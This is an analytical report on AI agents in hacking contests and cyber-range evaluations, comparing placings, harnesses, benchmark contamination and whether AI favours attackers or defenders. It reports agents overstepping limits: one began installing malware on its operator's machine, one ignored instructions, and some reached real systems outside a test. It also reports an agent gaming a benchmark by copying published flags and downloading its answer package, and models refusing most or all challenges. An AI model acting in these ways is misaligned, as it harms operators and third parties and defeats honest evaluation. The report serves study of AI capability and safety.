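Other errors were more serious. Dan Borges, a security engineer on the red team, had agents install malware on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage of his attack. One agent began installing the malware on Borges's own computer to find out what it did, which he called "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard". Qweary interrupted Swarnam after noticing that it had ignored a repeated instruction to remove traces of its activity. Borges and Qweary caught these mistakes because they were watching the agents' work.

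The attackers' agents did not always need constant supervision. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one of his agents noticed newly installed software on a blue team's machine, found its default password, got in and began sharing the password with the other agents. The newspaper doesn't name the blue team, but Cowen and Anderson were attacking only the AI team, so the new software was probably Claude's. Cowen still said that agents are only as good as the people using them, and he and Anderson gave theirs narrow tasks and tried to catch serious errors.

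Qweary believes that red-team members with agents are pulling further ahead of those without, and that the volume of their attacks may overwhelm any blue team, even an automated one. The final is a poor test of the second claim because experts directed the attacking agents and could correct them, while the defending agents worked mostly alone. The regional was a fairer comparison because the student defenders also had Claude, but nobody has published how much they used it or which teams it helped.

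## What the contests have in common and where they differ

Machines have placed anywhere from first to last against people. The table leaves out DARPA's two tournaments, which had no human entrants, and shows only the best-known AI entries in each contest. "Mostly autonomous" means people reportedly gave little help during the contest.

| Date | Contest and format | Entrant | Role of people | Place | Field | Main difference in conditions |
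|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | DEF CON final, attack-defence | Mayhem | Autonomous, with one overnight repair | 15th | 15 | Simplified operating system, mislabelled traffic data |
| Feb 2025 | Western collegiate qualifier, live defence | Claude | Mostly autonomous | 10th | 28 | Lighter attacks on Claude |
| Mar 2025 | picoCTF, jeopardy | Claude | Partly through a chat window | 297th | 10,460 | Student contest |
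| Mar 2025 | AI vs Humans, jeopardy | CAI; Claude | Mostly autonomous | 20th; 30th | 403 | Only puzzles that entrants could solve on their own machines |
| Mar 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse, jeopardy | CAI | Mostly autonomous | 859th | 8,129 | Builders stopped CAI after three hours |
| Mar 2025 | Western collegiate regional, live defence | Claude | Mostly autonomous | 6th | 9 | No physical devices to defend |
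| Apr 2025 | PlaidCTF and DEF CON qualifier, jeopardy | Claude | Mostly autonomous | No solves | – | Expert challenges |
| Jun 2025 | Airbnb, jeopardy | Claude | Not stated | 39th | About 180 | Invited technology companies |
| Jun 2025 | HackerOne US ranking | XBOW | Staff reviewed each finding | 1st | – | Volume counted for a lot |
| 2025 | University network, penetration test | ARTEMIS | Autonomous, with an observer | 2nd | 18 | Ten hours, IT staff knew of the test |
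| Oct 2025 | Dragos, jeopardy | CAI | AI-augmented | 6th | Over 1,000 | People submitted flags and took hints |
| Nov 2025 | NeuroGrid, jeopardy | CAI | AI-augmented | 1st among AI teams | 120 active AI teams | Separate ranking from human-only teams |
| 2026 | BSidesSF, jeopardy | Veria Labs | Mostly autonomous | 1st | 688 | 16 teams tied on points |
| 2026 | BearcatCTF, jeopardy | Three-agent system | Mostly autonomous | 20th | 362 | Builders may have set the order of work |
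| Mar 2026 | Western collegiate regional, live defence | Claude team | Mostly autonomous | 5th | 9 | Three devices out of reach |
| Apr 2026 | Collegiate national final, live defence | Claude team | Mostly autonomous | 7th | 11 | Attackers used agents too |
| Jul 2026 | Codegate final, jeopardy | KAIST's AI Hacker | Autonomous | 18th | 21 | Guest entry, no qualifying round |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | HackerOne ranking | Tenzai | Not stated | 1st | – | Open-weight model |

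### Easy and expert contests, puzzles and live defence

Difficulty has the clearest effect, because the puzzle contests Claude entered in March and April 2025 had the same format and Claude apparently used the same model throughout. Claude solved most of the challenges in AI vs Humans and picoCTF and none at the two expert events. The 2026 results fit this pattern, although they came from different agents. Veria Labs' system won at BSidesSF, where the challenges were easy to medium, and KAIST's agent finished near the bottom at Codegate, where nearly all its opponents had advanced from a qualifying round.

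Puzzles and live defence are harder to compare. Anthropic writes that Claude often placed in the top 25% in 2025. It did so in three of its seven contests, all of them puzzle contests: picoCTF (top 3%), AI vs Humans (top 19% of 161 teams) and Airbnb (top 22%). In the two defence rounds, it placed in the top 36% and the top 67%. The lower defence placings may reflect differences in the opponents as well as a weakness in defence. Thousands of school students entered picoCTF, while the student teams in the regional had qualified for it. In a field of nine, one place also changes the percentile by 11 points.

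In several puzzle contests, an agent rose quickly in the rankings and then stalled, as Claude did at Airbnb, CAI at Dragos and KAIST's agent at Codegate. An agent's placing therefore depends partly on how long the contest lasts. If Airbnb's organisers had stopped after an hour, Claude would have placed fourth instead of 39th.

### Which teams count in a percentile

A team's percentile is its place divided by the number of teams, and that number depends on whether it includes teams that registered but solved nothing.

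| Contest and entrant | Place | Registered teams | Teams with a solve | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, Claude | 297th | 10,460 | 6,533 | Top 2.8% | Top 4.5% |
| AI vs Humans, CAI | 20th | 403 | 158 | Top 5.0% | Top 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 859th | 8,129 | 3,994 | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% |

Petrov and Volkov write that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans. CAI finished ahead of 7,270 of the 8,129 teams, or 89%. But 4,135 of those it beat solved nothing, and many of them may never have opened a challenge. Among teams with at least one solve, CAI finished ahead of 78%.

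Ranking only the teams that solved something isn't always right, because some teams try hard and still solve nothing. At PlaidCTF, about 70% of the teams solved nothing, including Claude, so this would remove Claude from the ranking. The ideal field would contain every team that made a serious attempt, but scoreboards don't show which teams did.

Percentiles also don't measure the strength of the field, so they can't show which of two agents in different contests is better. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) mentions an agent called STRIATUM-CTF that finished first of 22 teams in a live contest. That is the top 4.5%, and so is Claude's 297th place among the 6,533 active picoCTF teams.

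### Harness

Petrov and Volkov's entries show how much the software around a model can affect its results. They entered Claude Code in AI vs Humans with little more than a prompt for solving CTF challenges. It solved 19 of 20 and finished 21st, one place behind CAI's custom-built system. A week later, it solved five of 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse. About two-thirds of the challenges there required a connection to an outside machine, which their harness was not designed to handle. That left about 21 it could attempt, so a fairer solve rate would be about 24% instead of 8%.

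*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, a benchmark study from April 2026, measures the effect of tools directly. It compares ten models on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, which come from student contests held between 2017 and 2023. All ten ran in a version of D-CIPHER, a harness in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan. Shapira lists the results for six of the models.

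| Model | Challenges solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 118 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 27.0% |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 36 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 13.5% |

These results came from Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools installed. On Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, Gemini 3 Pro solved only 42.5% of the challenges, 9.5 points less than on Kali. That difference is larger than the gap between the two best models, so giving them different tools could have reversed their order. Extra advice in the prompt, such as tips for each category, often made results worse when the tools were good. Pairing a strong model with a weaker one also did worse than using a single model, although the BearcatCTF system divided its work among three models of different strengths.

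The study warns that the low scores at the bottom of the table may partly reflect a poor fit between model and harness. Other comparisons suggest that no harness is best for every model. The survey reports that D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench and an older harness, EnIGMA, solved 13.5%. But *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found EnIGMA ahead with each of the three models tested. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, reports that matching the harness to the model changed results in attack-defence tasks by a factor of up to 2.6.

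Beyond a certain point, a more elaborate harness may add little. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web challenges. Unmodified Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specially built agents, and struggled with the same kinds of challenge. According to Shapira, the planner in one of their agents identified the right kind of flaw in 23 challenges, and only four of those attempts failed. Most of the failures therefore came from not recognising the flaw. ARTEMIS had the same difficulty on the university network. It missed some flaws that it could exploit after the researchers gave it hints.

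A model may also score badly because it refuses to take part. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of a set of challenges from Cybench, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4%. Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts, so it must have succeeded in all the rest. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. On a contest scoreboard, such a model would look the same as one that had tried every challenge and failed.

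### Parallel copies and spending

Running more copies of an agent makes it faster, and speed often decides the order of teams with equal scores. In AI vs Humans, the agents in 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd place had all solved 19 challenges. The slowest could have gained up to 13 places by solving the same challenges faster.

Extra copies can also make repeated attempts at the same challenge. In an evaluation by Meta that Shapira describes, the model Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench's 40 challenges on a single attempt and 97.0% when any of ten attempts counted. If its failures had been random, it would almost certainly have solved every challenge within ten attempts. The remaining 3% is about one challenge, which the model apparently could not solve even with repeated attempts.

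Muse Spark typically used about 20,000 output tokens to solve a challenge, but the hardest ones it solved took between 240,000 and 360,000. An entrant limited to 100,000 tokens per challenge would have done well on most challenges but failed the hardest, which are usually worth the most points.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens on short tasks. This low limit keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do. For long simulated attacks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and the newer models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

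### Human help

The human help given to the entries in the table ranged from submitting CAI's flags by hand at Dragos to repairing Mayhem's software overnight, so a single label such as "autonomous" can't describe them all. The teams that chose to use AI at NeuroGrid may also have been stronger to begin with, which would affect any comparison with the other teams.

People can also hold an agent back. In an earlier study at RAND, people with help from 2025 language models almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour with little guidance. But these models were newer and, unlike the earlier ones, could run commands themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much the people had slowed the older models down.

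### Prior exposure to the tasks

Lee and his co-authors built CTFusion to test agents on live contests, where no solutions have been published that a model could have memorized or could look up. Their software enters several agents under one team account, so the experiment doesn't add a team to the scoreboard for each agent. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the contest server receives only the first correct flag for each challenge.

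Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each ran in two harnesses, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% of the challenges in five live contests held in 2025. Judging from the percentages, there were 176 live challenges, and the best combination of model and harness solved 17.

Exposure may explain part of this gap, but the live challenges could have been harder. The two sets seem broadly similar in difficulty based on CTFtime's ratings, but the ratings are crude, and Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the benchmark was still useful for comparing them.

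In a further test, two of the models were told not to use prior knowledge of the particular challenge, and the number of solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models had been recalling known solutions. But a model can't forget on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge.

The evidence of copying is much stronger. When the researchers gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its solve rate on the benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases in which it copied a flag from a public source and eight in which it looked up a written solution. In one case, the agent downloaded the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers, and printed the flag. People also search the web during contests, so banning search would make the test less realistic. Live contests can allow unlimited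 search because nobody has published the answers yet.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. *CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that the best model in the original NYU CTF Bench paper, GPT-4, solved 10 of the 200 challenges, or 5%. Claude Opus 4.5's 59% is almost 12 times as high. Much of that improvement is probably real, given how well agents did in live contests in 2026, but solutions to these challenges have been public for years and newer models may have learned from them.

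### Controlled tests of longer attacks

Most contest puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves many steps across several machines. Agents have often done worse on longer tasks. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models attacked ten virtual machines and earned partial credit for each checkpoint. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

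AISI measures longer attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes grouping the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress.

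In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. With only ten attempts each, this difference could be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

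The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from December 2026, and reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6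 Astra.

The conditions were still easier than in many real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Its machines had automated protection, but no security team responded to alerts. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. However, the models might have done better with internet access or a person steering them.

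Agents in some 2026 capture-the-flag evaluations also reached real systems or people outside the simulation, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

These tests make the contest placings look dated. For every placing where the model is known, its developer has since released a newer one. Claude's puzzle results from spring 2025 came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even Tenzai's model, GLM-5.2, already has a successor. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and the two newest models AISI had tested by May were well above the trend. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not seem to have any public contest placings against people.

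AISI's time horizons can't be compared directly with Petrov and Volkov's estimate of about an hour for the agents at Cyber Apocalypse. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, a horizon of 16 minutes, but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%, and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The human times also come from different sources. Petrov and Volkov counted from when a team first opened a challenge, while AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

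### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

Anthropic concluded from its 2025 contests that AI would probably make defence harder in the near term. It argues that models can automate simple attacks, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Agents have won puzzle contests but never placed above the middle of the field in live defence against a full red team, which seems to support this conclusion, although the two kinds of contest were held under very different conditions.

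| Setting | Opponent | Length | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy contest | None | Hours or days, divided into separate puzzles | Usually none |
| The Last Ones | None | About 20 hours for a person | None for setting off alarms |
| Zero Energy | Automated protection only | 15 or 43 hours for a typical successful run | Nobody responded to alerts |
| Collegiate national final, 2026 | Two experts with agents | 16 hours over two days | Lost points for downtime and intrusions |

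The attacking agents mostly worked on fixed puzzles with no opponent, while the defending agents faced red teams of experts who could change their approach and exploit mistakes. The results may therefore differ because agents do worse against active opponents, whether they are attacking or defending.

Scoring also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they keep losing points while a service is down, whereas submitting a wrong flag usually carries no penalty. In the collegiate competition, however, a team can lose several machines and still win if its opponents lose more.

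The claim that attackers need to succeed only once also depends on what counts as success. If a defender stops 99% of attacks and faces 100 independent attempts, the chance of stopping them all is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). But an attack with 32 steps gives the defender 32 chances to notice it. If each step carries a 5% risk of detection, the attacker has a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95³²). AISI's ranges leave out this advantage for defenders because nobody is watching for attacks.

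Long contests once seemed to be a particular problem for defending agents. In 2025 Claude lost track of its work during collegiate rounds of eight and 16 hours. The Zero Energy runs suggest that newer models can pursue one attack for that long or longer. They might also be better at long defence, but no comparable defensive test of these models seems to be public.

Tests that give agents both roles on the same systems compare attack and defence more fairly. In the 23 Hack The Box matches between agents, the defenders' apparent advantage was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep their service fully available. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success rates of 20% to 40% on tasks that combine attack and defence, compared with about 70% on questions about security knowledge.

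Shapira describes another such test, BountyBench, which uses 40 vulnerabilities from real bug bounties. With up to three attempts, the best agents found 12.5% of the flaws without help. When they knew what the flaw was, they exploited up to 67.5% and patched up to 90%. On these figures, patching a known flaw is easier than exploiting it, and finding it is hardest. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, though a defender has to find many while an attacker may need only one. The 90% patching figure may be too high, because in the AI Cyber Challenge many patches that passed every automatic test were wrong.

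Attackers may have another advantage that these contests can't measure, because a red team has to attack the networks it is given, while a criminal can look for the weakest among thousands. XBOW owed much of its success on HackerOne to choosing promising targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. He also cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

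AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges. The results would be much better evidence of which side gains if the same model also played the defender for the same number of hours, and the attacker lost points for every action the defender detected.
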